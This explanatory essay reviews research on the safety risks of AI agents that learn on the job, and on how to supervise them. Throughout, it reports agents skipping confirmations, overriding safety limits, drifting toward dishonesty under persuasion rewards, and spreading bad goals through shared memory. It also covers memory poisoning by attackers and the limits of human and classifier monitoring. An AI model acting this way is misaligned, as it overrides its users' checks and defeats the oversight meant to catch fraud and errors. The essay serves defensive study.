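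The early tasks put ordinary pressure on the agent to be quick, thorough or consistent, and none includes an unsafe request. For example, the agent might learn to gather every relevant record before a medical appointment. That helps with the appointment, but doing the same when an employer asks for information would be a serious mistake. The agent can complete every safety test without breaking a rule.

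Das and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. Agents that had learned completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for copies that had not. The agents that had learned also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the copies failed none.

The zero is mostly a result of how Das and colleagues chose the tests. An automated search rewrote each task up to five times, looking for versions in which the learning agent failed and its copy stayed safe. A fairer comparison, though still one drawn from a search for failures, includes all the versions it tried. Across these 3,435 versions, the learning agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the copies 833 times (24%). Only the learning agent failed in 514 cases, and only the copy failed in 242. Learning therefore increased failures overall, although learning or chance sometimes prevented them.

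Das and colleagues report that the difference is extremely unlikely to be due to chance. They probably overstate how unlikely it is, because they count several rewritten versions of a task as separate evidence. Kimi K2.5 also judged all the results, including its own.

The failures were most common when agents changed their tools, at 56%, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory. One agent rewrote a tool that removed private details by default, so that it removed them only if asked. Shao and colleagues saw a similar problem when an agent built a tool to strip names and phone numbers from customer data, then later used it on medical records and left in ages and postcodes that could identify the patients.

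One type of failure, which Das and colleagues call guardrail erosion, closely resembles the problem with Harker's invoices. An agent learns that a task is urgent, or that a procedure worked last time, and treats this as permission to skip a confirmation. This happened in 45% of the tests for it. Kimi K2.5 also overrode a safety limit more often in the reasoning it wrote before acting, in 39% of records after learning compared with 21% without learning.

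### Goals learned from rewards at work

An agent that gives A's records to B may have applied an old fact or rule where it doesn't belong, without any change in its goals. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that learning on the job could also change an agent's goals. It proposes three ways this could happen, but there is much less evidence for them than for misapplied memories.

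One way experience can change an agent's behaviour is by teaching it goals based on whatever its work rewards, since learning on the job is in effect more training. A developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour before release, but has much less control over what the job rewards. The essay cites research in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way made it behave badly in many other situations. If a job takes weeks, success may also depend on planning for distant results, which could make an agent more inclined to pursue its aims by whatever means work.

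In the closest experiment, El and Zou (2025, *Moloch's Bargain*) had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, then trained the models on the messages the audiences preferred. They instructed the models to stay truthful, but harmful content, such as false claims about a product, became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons.

Some of the increases are small in absolute terms. Disinformation in one model's social media posts nearly tripled, but only from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Misrepresentation in the other model's sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6% under the same training method, and disinformation in that model's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. El and Zou show that rewarding persuasion can make a model less honest, even when its instructions forbid it. They don't show that either model acquired deception as a goal, and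 each model went through a single round of training rather than months of work.

### Goals revised by reflection

An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. Richard Ngo, a writer on AI alignment, uses the term "value systematization" for coming to see one's existing values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. His main example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and comes to care mainly about maximising welfare.

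*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists several things that could lead an agent to do this. It might find that being helpful conflicts with being honest, and decide that one always comes first. It might face a situation nobody has given it instructions for. It might change its mind about a basic concept, for example by concluding that consciousness isn't what it had assumed. Developers may even encourage reflection. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its core values and endorse them.

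An agent with memory can write down its conclusions and start from them the next day. Reflection would then matter far more, for better or worse, since the agent could also keep an improved understanding of what people want.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a few stored lines about values can have a lasting effect. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, had a Claude Opus 5 agent improve programs over 15 sessions, with a short statement of values to read at the start of each. Across six kinds of task, agents whose statement favoured openness to change scored higher than agents given no values, and agents whose statement favoured conservation scored lower. The groups also wrote different kinds of programs.

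In the main experiment, the researchers drafted the value statements with a language model's help and restored the original wording before every session. When they let agents revise their own values, the differences in performance shrank, because the best agents got worse and the worst got better. So stored values can affect a lot of later work, and agents will rewrite them if allowed to. But the experiment didn't test safety, and it doesn't show that an agent would revise its goals without being invited to.

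Some researchers expect agents to reflect only on their methods. An agent could think hard about how to carry out its instructions without ever asking whether they are worth carrying out, and developers have good reason to build agents that way. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues, however, that choosing a method often involves deciding whether an intermediate goal is worth pursuing. It also argues that an agent that can question small goals can question large ones, although it is less obvious whether the agent would.

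The reply seems strong for the invoice agent, which can do its job without reflecting on why firms should pay their suppliers. But the firm would still have reason to worry, because an agent that reflects only on its methods could conclude that phone checks are nearly always a waste of time, skip them, and send a large payment to a fraudster.

### Spread through shared memory

Agents that share a memory could also pass goals to one another. Chatbots have reportedly done this indirectly already, by adopting unusual personas and persuading users to post text online that brings out the same persona in other chatbots. Agents with a shared memory or shared weight updates wouldn't need people to post the text.

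*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* relays an argument from Alex Mallen that if copies of an agent can write to a common memory, the most worrying goals would tend to spread further than others. An agent that cares about having influence in the long run has a reason to make future agents care about the same thing, while an agent that cares about writing polite emails has no particular reason to pass that goal on.

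*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents bad goals through their instructions. The agents could store those goals so that later agents pursued them, including agents built on different models. When the researchers disabled the memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files. Agents can therefore pass on bad goals once they have them, but the experiment leaves open whether such goals would arise during ordinary work.

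Storing everything as text has mixed effects on this risk. People can read the shared file and notice a strange goal. But if the files contain everything that makes an agent what it is, another agent can easily copy them without stealing any weights. According to the essay, shared memories that people can't read are still the greater danger.

Bad habits can spread between agents without any change in the agents' goals. If a vendor lets its invoice agents share what they learn about suppliers, the note about Harker could reach its agents at every other firm that buys from Harker, even though no clerk at those firms made the phone call.

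### Whether character training would hold

Developers train models to have a stable character, with consistent values and manners. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism that this training will improve until even a lot of further learning can't easily override it. If so, an agent might adapt to its job and reflect on its goals without moving far from its original values.

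Research on how safety training wears off supports this reply under some conditions. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) finds that models often learn refusals that are unlike anything else they would write, which makes the refusals easy for later training to overwrite. Mixing safety examples into the later training doesn't reliably prevent this. Models kept their safe behaviour better when they learned from responses that explained why a request was harmful and suggested an alternative, in language closer to their own. Character training may therefore last longer when it fits well with the rest of what the model has learned.

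But this research concerns changes to the weights. An agent that learns by writing notes keeps all of its original training, and even that may not be enough to make it refuse harmful requests. The Qwen3-Coder agent's weights never changed, yet it refused only about half of the requests for malicious code when its own strategies were in its context.

### Memories that an attacker plants

Everything described so far could happen without an attacker. In memory poisoning, someone deliberately gets an agent to store something that will make it misbehave later. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the memory. According to Lin and colleagues, an agent can pick up the harmful content from a document or web page it reads while working, and save it as if it were useful.

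A planted memory is worse than an ordinary malicious instruction because it persists after the session ends. It can go unused for weeks until a matching task comes up. A filter that checks one session at a time may miss the attack, because the note looks harmless when it is saved and the agent later appears to be following its own notes. Deleting the planted memory may not end the problem, because the agent may already have drawn other lessons from it. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which removing harmful skills restored little of an agent's lost performance, while removing everything the agent had derived from them restored more.

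The results on ordinary memory don't predict how often such an attack would succeed, because accidental failures depend on what the agent has stored, while an attacker can keep trying until something works. But accidental drift can make an attack easier, since the agent may already have written the rule that a fraudster would otherwise have to plant.

### How an exception becomes a habit

The findings suggest how the note about Harker could go wrong by June:

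- **In March, the note overstates what the clerk said.** She told the agent that she had just checked these details. The agent recorded that it didn't need to wait. Lin and colleagues report that agents' notes sometimes state a claim more confidently than the user did.
- **In April, the agent shortens its notes.** It merges the line about Harker with a similar one about another supplier, and the result says that overdue invoices from regular suppliers don't need a phone check. Nobody at the firm ever said this, just as nobody had promised employee C £20,000.
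- **In May, the rule seems to work.** Payments go out sooner and suppliers complain less. The agent takes this as evidence that the rule is right, as the customer-service agent did with refunds.
- **In June, a fraudster writes in Harker's name.** The email mentions an overdue invoice and gives new bank details. The agent's search brings up the rule, which fits perfectly, and the agent pays.

This story combines results from separate experiments, and none of them measured how often all the steps would occur together. Each step could be quite unlikely and still matter over six months. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a note leaves out the reason for an exception, the same chance that the agent then turns it into a general rule, and the same chance that a fraudulent email exploits the rule before anyone notices. Each exception would then have a 0.8% chance of leading to a fraudulent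 payment. If the clerk made 50 exceptions, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such payment would be about 33%. These rates are invented, and a careful firm's would probably be much lower.

The firm could test whether the notes are the cause with the method of Al-Tawaha and colleagues. It would send the same fake emails to three copies of the agent: one with the March notes, one with the June notes, and one with no notes. If only the copy with the June notes pays, the cause is something the agent wrote after March. The line might still be hard to find, because the rule that caused the payment may not mention Harker, bank details or the clerk's phone call.

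## Why supervisors lose track of a long-running agent

The clerk could have stopped the June payment to Harker's impostor with one phone call, but only if she had seen the payment and known enough about Harker to find it odd. Both get harder the longer an agent works by itself.

### More actions than anyone can read

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, counting every file it opens and every message it sends. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action for six hours gets through 720 of them, or 36%. If she looks after fifty such agents, they take 100,000 actions a day and she sees 0.72%. If ten of those actions are harmful and she picks at random, the chance that her sample includes at least one is

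1 − (1 − 0.0072)¹⁰ ≈ 7%

She also has to recognise a harmful action when she sees it. If she catches 13.6% of the ones she sees, as the testers in Anthropic's trial did, her chance of stopping even one falls to about 1%. The firm could hire more reviewers, but to have a 95% chance of checking at least one of the ten harmful actions, it would need 36 people to review about 26% of all actions.

This problem depends on how many actions the agents take. The invoice agent takes about 80 per working day, and the clerk could look at all of them in 40 minutes. A coding agent that runs all day, or a vendor's thousand invoice agents, would take far more actions than she could review.

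A firm can do much better than random sampling by having a model choose which actions a person reviews. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for one such model, a classifier that judges whether another model's action is dangerous. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of the actions in which an agent really had gone beyond what the user wanted. If ten of 100,000 actions were harmful, a classifier with those error rates would flag about eight of them and raise about 400 false alarms. One reviewer could read every flagged action in three and a half hours.

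The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. A stricter version of the classifier missed only 6.6%, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and a firm would need twelve people to read the resulting 8,500 false alarms a day.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that some harmful actions look fine by themselves because the information needed to judge them may be somewhere else. The June payment goes to a regular supplier for an overdue invoice, and a rule in the agent's notes allows it. To see the problem, a reviewer would need to find the fraudster's email, the rule, and what happened on the clerk's phone call in March, and she won't find all that in 30 seconds.

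In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Sometimes it treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one later, much as the invoice agent did with the clerk's exception for Harker.

### Watching something that rarely goes wrong

Engineers met this problem long before AI agents existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined industrial plants where a control system did the work and a person watched in case it failed. She cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Plants often made operators keep a log to hold their attention,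 but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The clerk can likewise click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how people watch an automatic system while doing other work. In four half-hour sessions on a flight simulator, 40 subjects steered and managed fuel by hand while also watching for malfunctions that an automatic system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant in one condition and switched between low and high every ten minutes in the other. After about 20 minutes, people noticed substantially fewer of the system's failures when its reliability was constant. But when monitoring was their only task, they did it very well in both conditions.

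The sessions were too short to test Bainbridge's half-hour limit, but they suggest that competing work is a large part of the problem, and nearly everyone who supervises an AI agent has competing work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that an agent's overseer is usually also its user, who wants the job finished. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, reports that experts become complacent as well as novices, and that practice alone doesn't overcome it. Training doesn't prevent the related habit of accepting an automatic system's wrong suggestions.

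People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from other objects about as well, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. Professional airport screeners and radiologists weren't reliably different from novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, possibly because some with weak results were never published, so the true effect may be smaller.

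In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) argue instead, from an experiment with 60 people, that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. The cause affects the remedy, since a rest might help someone whose mind wanders but not someone who has stopped expecting to find anything. All these experiments used pictures, so they are indirect evidence about people who read commands or invoices.

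A more reliable agent would probably let fewer errors through in total, even with a bored reviewer. In the image experiment, people missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare, but that came to only about three misses per thousand images, compared with about 35 when targets were common. As the agent improved, though, the reviewer would contribute less and less, and a firm that counted on her to catch the one large fraud of the year would be overestimating its protection.

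### Approval fatigue

Software developers call their version of this "approval fatigue", when people answer so many permission requests that they stop reading them. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code is consistent with this, as is the finding that Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity, another AI company, also considers approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

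*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which agents tried to do more than their users had asked for. People who approved actions one at a time let through 40% of the overreaching actions (96 of 238), while Anthropic's testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands. Each person in the experiment saw seven overreaching actions, compared with one dangerous command for each of Anthropic's testers. The research on rare targets would predict more misses by Anthropic's testers, though the two studies also used different actions.

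The experiment also had some people write permission rules in advance, which would reduce the number of prompts they had to answer. Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than those who answered prompts. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Even a careful reader can't always judge a permission prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what would happen. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Because all the reports involve damage, they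 can't show how often automatic approval does harm.

Fatigue causes another problem if the agent learns from approvals, as the invoice agent with nightly training does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. A product shouldn't treat repeated approval as evidence that the user wants the same decision next time. Mitchell and colleagues describe the resulting loop, in which poor oversight produces poor training data, which then produces a system that needs better oversight.

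### Replacing the prompts with a classifier

Auto mode, Anthropic's answer to approval fatigue, lets the classifier make most of these decisions. The company released it as a preview on 24 March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and to everyone in July, before making it the default for many users in August. It handles each action in one of three ways:

- Reading files, searching, and editing files inside the project go ahead without a check, because they do little harm or are easy to undo.
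- The classifier checks everything else, such as commands, web requests and changes outside the project, and lets through what it judges safe.
- If it blocks an action, the agent has to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it has to stop and ask a person.

The classifier receives the user's request and the action the agent is about to take, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

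In Anthropic's trial, the classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and it did equally well late in a session. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves, so they may have used the two modes for different work. The comparison also concerns typical users. Anthropic says the classifier could be a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

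For permission prompts in coding, fatigue is largely taking people out of the loop before agents' memory improves. Users gave up many of the prompts while agents still forgot most of what they learned. By June, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. The share with a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

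Fatigue is probably only one reason. Agents improved over the same months, so some users may have had good grounds to trust them more. People also want to work faster. On team and enterprise plans, users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though keen users may have adopted it first.

The same people still do some supervising. They reject many of the agent's plans, and Anthropic's autonomy study found that experienced users interrupt it more often than new ones do. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he turns the prompts back on and reads each review himself. People like him no longer approve each step, but they still make the decisions they care about. If agents with good memories arrive in such workplaces,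 most of the step-by-step approvals will already be gone, and the agents will remove some of the remaining conversations about the work.

### When the agent knows the job better

By June the invoice agent has handled 2,500 invoices, and the clerk has handled only those it asked her about. She may not know that Harker changed its billing in April or why the agent now pays another supplier early. If she leaves, her replacement will never have done the job.

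Bainbridge described the same gap in industrial plants. Operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they forget what they don't use. She worried that the first automated plants relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later supervisors wouldn't have those skills. Operators also need time to build a picture of what the plant is currently doing, so those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift. If the clerk needs twenty minutes to catch up before she can answer a one-minute question well, she will be tempted to answer without catching up.

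An automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so nobody notices it getting worse until it is out of control. Suppose the delivery records start arriving late and the agent learns to pay without them. The payments still go out on time, so the clerk has no reason to ask what changed.

Bainbridge thought it was impossible for a person to supervise a system installed because it makes better decisions than they do, since the person can't settle which of them is right when they disagree. This seems too strong for invoices, because the clerk can check a bank account by phoning the supplier, without knowing every supplier's habits. It applies better to decisions with no outside check, such as whether a design for a new accounting system will cause trouble in two years.

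Some of the best measurements of skill loss come from doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for growths called adenomas, and AI can point out likely ones on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a Polish study of how doctors who had started using such a tool performed without it. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, Scientific American reports.

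That is a large drop in a short time, but the study compared two periods without a control group. The 19 doctors may have examined different kinds of patients in the second period, for example. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the drop as a signal that needs further testing.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors did a total of 5,013 examinations, some before they had an AI tool, some while they used it, and some after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after. Allowing for chance, the true rate afterwards could have been from about 23% to 31%, so a moderate loss is still possible. The less experienced doctors found polyps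 more often while they had the tool, but the improvement didn't clearly last after they lost access to it.

The two studies don't settle whether a few months of AI assistance makes experienced doctors worse. The doctors in both kept doing the examination themselves, but the clerk has mostly stopped processing invoices. Her skill might therefore fade faster, although neither study measured that.

People may also never gain the skill they need to supervise. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior software developers. Those who worked with AI help scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code by hand. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors, which a supervisor has to do. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial measured learning over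 a single task, so it is more relevant to people new to a job than to experienced workers whose skills may fade.

### What the firm loses by stopping the agent

A supervisor who suspects something is wrong also has to be willing to stop the agent, and the agent's accumulated memory could make her less willing. This argument is based on how such agents work, and the numbers below are invented.

In January the firm can switch its invoice agent off at no great cost. The clerk still knows the job and can take over that afternoon. By June the agent has stored 300 lessons. If each takes ten minutes of the clerk's time to explain again, at $60 an hour, then wiping the memory costs $3,000, plus whatever mistakes the agent makes while it relearns. The firm would gain from a reset only if

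q × L > C

where q is the chance that the memory contains something harmful, L is the loss it would cause, and C is the cost of starting again. If the possible loss is $50,000, a firm that cares only about money would wait until it thought the chance was above 6%. In January, when C was close to zero, the slightest suspicion would have been enough.

The problem is worse if the clerk has moved to another job, because then nobody can repeat the explanations. Even pausing the agent becomes awkward when no one else can pay the bills. Bainbridge argues that when a physical process is simple and cheap to shut down, shutting it down is the best response to a fault. An aircraft can't be shut down in flight, so somebody has to keep it stable while they work out what is wrong. An agent that has run a firm's payments for a year could become similarly hard to shut down.

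Firms already depend on long-serving employees in this way and cope through handovers and written procedures. An agent that learns by writing text should be easier to replace than a person because another model can take over its notes, though the notes would include the bad rule about overdue invoices. The argument is much stronger for an agent whose lessons are in its weights, since the firm can't give those to another vendor's model. Going back to an earlier snapshot would erase less of what the agent has learned than a full reset, but the firm would first have to work out when the problem began.

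### Reviewing less and reviewing better

The evidence on fatigue mostly concerns people who have too much to review, so it doesn't show that people are useless as supervisors. Someone who reviews a few well-chosen actions, with time to investigate each one, might catch more problems than someone who has to approve every action.

The classifier flags 83% of the harmful actions, and a person who sees every action catches 13.6%. A reviewer who reads only the flagged actions would therefore need to recognise just about one in six of the harmful ones to do as well as that person.

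*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the trade-off. An automatic guard scores 125 actions and sends the riskier ones to a reviewer. The reviewer is perfect for the first 25, then gets two percentage points less reliable with each further action, down to a minimum of 20%. When the guard sent the reviewer everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. The best setting sent 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. A reviewer who didn't start to tire until after 50 actions did best when sent 72% of the actions. These results depend on the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, which the paper didn't test on real people. But if fatigue is anything like this steep, sending a reviewer more work can make a system less safe.

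Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that supports the same conclusion with real people. The trial included 105,934 women and compared AI-supported reading of the scans with standard reading by two radiologists. With AI support, the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower, and they found cancer in 6.4 women per thousand, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. At follow-up, the share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same in both groups. But the radiologists knew what they were looking for, and later tests could confirm who had cancer. A person supervising a learning agent may have neither advantage.

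Reviewing rarely also brings back some of the earlier problems. The clerk gets less practice, and about 98% of what the classifier flags would still be harmless. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on operator training, because their operators would rarely have to act.

Some of that practice can happen during the work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search images for letters that rarely appeared. People found more of these letters when the researchers mixed in extra images that always contained one and told them afterwards where it was. Many countries already require something similar at airports, where software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of bags. In the experiment, though, the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones.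 If the firm planted fake requests to change bank details, the clerk would probably get better at noticing those but not duplicate bills. A learning agent can also start making a kind of mistake that nobody has thought to plant.

How the firm chooses the few cases she reviews may therefore matter more than how carefully she reads them. The agent handles about 96 invoices a week, so a random sample of ten would include the fraudulent Harker payment about one time in ten. If the firm sends her every payment to new bank details, regardless of any exceptions the agent has learned, she will see the Harker payment and can phone Harker before the money leaves.

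## Ways to supervise a learning agent without approving every step

Even if the clerk stops the payment to Harker's impostor, the rule that led to it will still be in the agent's notes and could cause a different mistake in July. A firm therefore has to supervise what the agent learns as well as what it does. Several arrangements could help, though researchers have tested only a few of them on working agents.

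### Memory that people can read and edit

DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, proposes four principles for an agent's memory of past events:

- People should be able to interpret the memories.
- People should be able to add and delete them.
- The memories should be in a form that people can detach from the rest of the system.
- The agent should not be able to edit them.

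In one of DeChant's examples, a household robot watches its owner borrow sugar from the flat next door. When the owner later asks it to bake cookies, the robot tries to fetch sugar the same way, without understanding that the neighbour has to give permission first. The agent's note about Harker similarly left out the clerk's phone call. If she had read the note in March, she could have corrected it in a few seconds.

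DeChant opposes letting an agent edit its own records because an agent rewarded for its reported results might change the records instead of improving its work. But the invoice agent has to revise its notes when Harker changes how it bills. The firm could resolve this by keeping an event log that the agent can't change and a separate file of lessons that it can. Each lesson would refer to the log entries that support it.

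If there are too many notes to read, people should also be able to ask questions about them in ordinary language, as DeChant suggests. The clerk could ask whether the agent has ever paid a new account without a phone call. A model would have to find the answer and might miss an entry, but she could check the entries it cited.

### Finding and correcting the note behind an action

The clerk can't tell just by reading a note whether it affects what the agent does. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, built a system for coding agents that tests this before any action with outside effects:

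1. The system removes or changes one retrieved note at a time and has the agent plan again. If the plan changes, the action depends on that note.
2. It checks whether the notes that matter are still true. It looks at the current files and settings where it can, and otherwise asks the developer a specific question.
3. It corrects any false note, keeps the old version for reference, and has the agent make a new plan.
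4. A separate check compares the new plan with the corrected notes, the safety rules and the agent's permissions.

Peng and colleagues tested the system on 150 coding tasks, 25 of which required the agent to stop safely instead of acting. In each task, they introduced an error into one relevant record and changed nothing else.

| Condition | Correct and safe | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct record | 80.7% | 0% |
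| Wrong record | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Record deleted | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong record, approval of each action | 36.0% | 0% |
| Wrong record, StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Approval prevented the unsafe actions, but the agent completed only 23.2% of the tasks that required it to act, compared with 92.8% with StateWise. The approver could refuse a bad action, but the incorrect record remained when the agent planned its next one. The approvals were simulated, and a tired person would probably have let some unsafe actions through.

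Deleting the record made the agent safer but not much more useful, because the agent needed the information. If the clerk finds a false note about Harker, she should usually correct it, not just delete it.

Memory can also help oversight by making a correction last. In 32 sequences of four tasks, Peng and colleagues cleared the conversation and workspace between tasks and kept only the memory. The agent completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly and safely when StateWise had a chance to correct the record in the first task, compared with 1% when the wrong record was left in place.

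These tests were easier than office work would be. Each had only one wrong record, and a simulated developer answered the questions. The system could also check many facts by looking at the computer, whereas confirming that a bank account belongs to Harker requires asking Harker.

### Whether the notes show what drives the agent

Removing a note and watching what changes is also a way to test whether the notes are faithful, meaning that they show what actually drives the agent's behaviour. Peng and colleagues call a record r decision-critical if

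P(T, S₋ᵣ) ≠ P(T, S)

Here P(T, S) is the action the agent plans for task T with retrieved notes S, and S₋ᵣ is the same set of notes with note r removed or changed. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so one comparison isn't enough. If the agent pays the fraudulent invoice in 18 of 20 runs with the rule about overdue invoices, but in only two of 20 without it, the rule is very probably the cause. If it still pays in 17 of 20 runs without the rule, something else is responsible.

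That could be another note. If two notes each give the agent enough reason to pay, removing only one won't stop the payment, so both look harmless. The firm would have to remove related notes together, or start with no notes and add them back in groups.

Memory can also help an agent explain its past actions, because a good log records, for example, which invoice the agent handled, which notes it retrieved and which check it skipped. DeChant notes that any explanation must start from an accurate history. But the log shows only what was available to the agent, and the agent's stated reason may still be incomplete. Anthropic reports finding a kind of mental workspace in Claude with thoughts that don't appear in its output.

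If the agent's weights are frozen, the firm knows that any lasting change since January is in the agent's notes, instructions, tools or surrounding program, even if nobody knows which line is responsible. An agent that trains every night also changes in its weights, so its notes could explain very little of what it has learned.

### What rollback can restore

Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works they reviewed. Rollback covers restoring an agent's stored information, undoing a partly finished job, and reversing an effect in the outside world. They think the last is the rarest.

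The firm can restore the agent's March notes in minutes. If the agent has cancelled one order but not yet placed its replacement, somebody has to finish the job or reverse it. The money the agent sent to the fraudster is gone unless a bank can recover it.

Restoring an agent's old notes can cause new mistakes. If a firm restores the notes from March, they won't include the payments the agent made in April and May, so the agent might pay those invoices again. The firm should therefore keep records of payments and promises separate from the lessons the agent has learned, and roll back only the lessons.

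Deleting a single bad note is less disruptive, but Ding and colleagues observe that copies often survive in summaries and other records derived from it. A complete repair needs a link from each payment to the notes behind it, and from each note to anything the agent derived from it. The agent's program has to save these links as the agent works, because people can't reliably reconstruct them months later.

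When an action can't be undone, a delay may protect the firm better than rollback. If the firm holds payments to new accounts for two days, the clerk can still cancel one after a supplier replies to a confirmation message. The delay will sometimes cost the firm a late fee or an early-payment discount.

### Drift limits and update logs

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a learning model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, with a new evaluation if it drifts too far. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a conceptual paper on running language models safely, offer a simple way to measure the change between two versions:

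D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the type of decision that version t makes on request x, such as paying, holding or asking. If the firm keeps 500 old invoices and the agent decides 15 of them differently this week, D is 3%. Someone then has to review those 15 decisions, because some of the changes may be improvements.

The measure can miss important changes. It counts paying the right account and paying the wrong one as the same decision, "pay", so Abbas and colleagues recommend also scoring whether decisions are correct. Comparing each version only with the previous one can also hide gradual drift. An agent that changes 1% of its decisions each week would never exceed a weekly limit of 2%, but after 26 weeks it could differ from the January version on up to 26% of cases. The firm should therefore compare each new version with the January version as well.

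A small overall change can also be serious. If the agent became willing to pay a fraudster in one case out of 500, its behavior would have changed in only 0.2% of cases. Abbas and colleagues set a separate limit on how likely each of the most severe failures may be, and good performance elsewhere can't make up for exceeding it. The firm could allow a 3% change overall but investigate any change in how the agent handles new bank details.

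An update log records what the agent learned, when, and from which conversation, so people can find out why the agent changed. After the June payment, the firm could use such a log to trace the rule about overdue invoices back to the April merger and then to the clerk's exception in March. For an agent that learns through its weights, the log could list the training examples, but it wouldn't show what the model learned from them.

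The agent must not be able to alter the log. Rein (2026) writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that AI systems involved in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their logs and written reasoning, which made the incidents much easier to notice. He argues that developers should protect the systems that record this evidence as carefully as any other critical security system.

Drift limits and logs are reasonable ideas, but there is little evidence of how well they work on agents that learn for months. The Oxford initiative says none of its proposals is fully developed.

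### Keeping some parts fixed

The Oxford initiative also suggests building models with stable components for safety and changeable ones for learning, instead of using the same weights for both. Abbas and colleagues suggest separating what changes quickly from what changes slowly. New information goes into memory first, where people can correct it, and developers train it into the weights only if it proves stable and the new version passes its tests. Harker's billing habits, for example, might never need to move from the notes into the weights.

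Another possibility is to check a model's internal workings after each update. In the Oxford initiative's example, researchers have identified 50 internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests. A program could check those features much faster than testing the model on every kind of request, and it might detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods describe a fixed model, and researchers don't yet have mature ways to track such features as a model learns.

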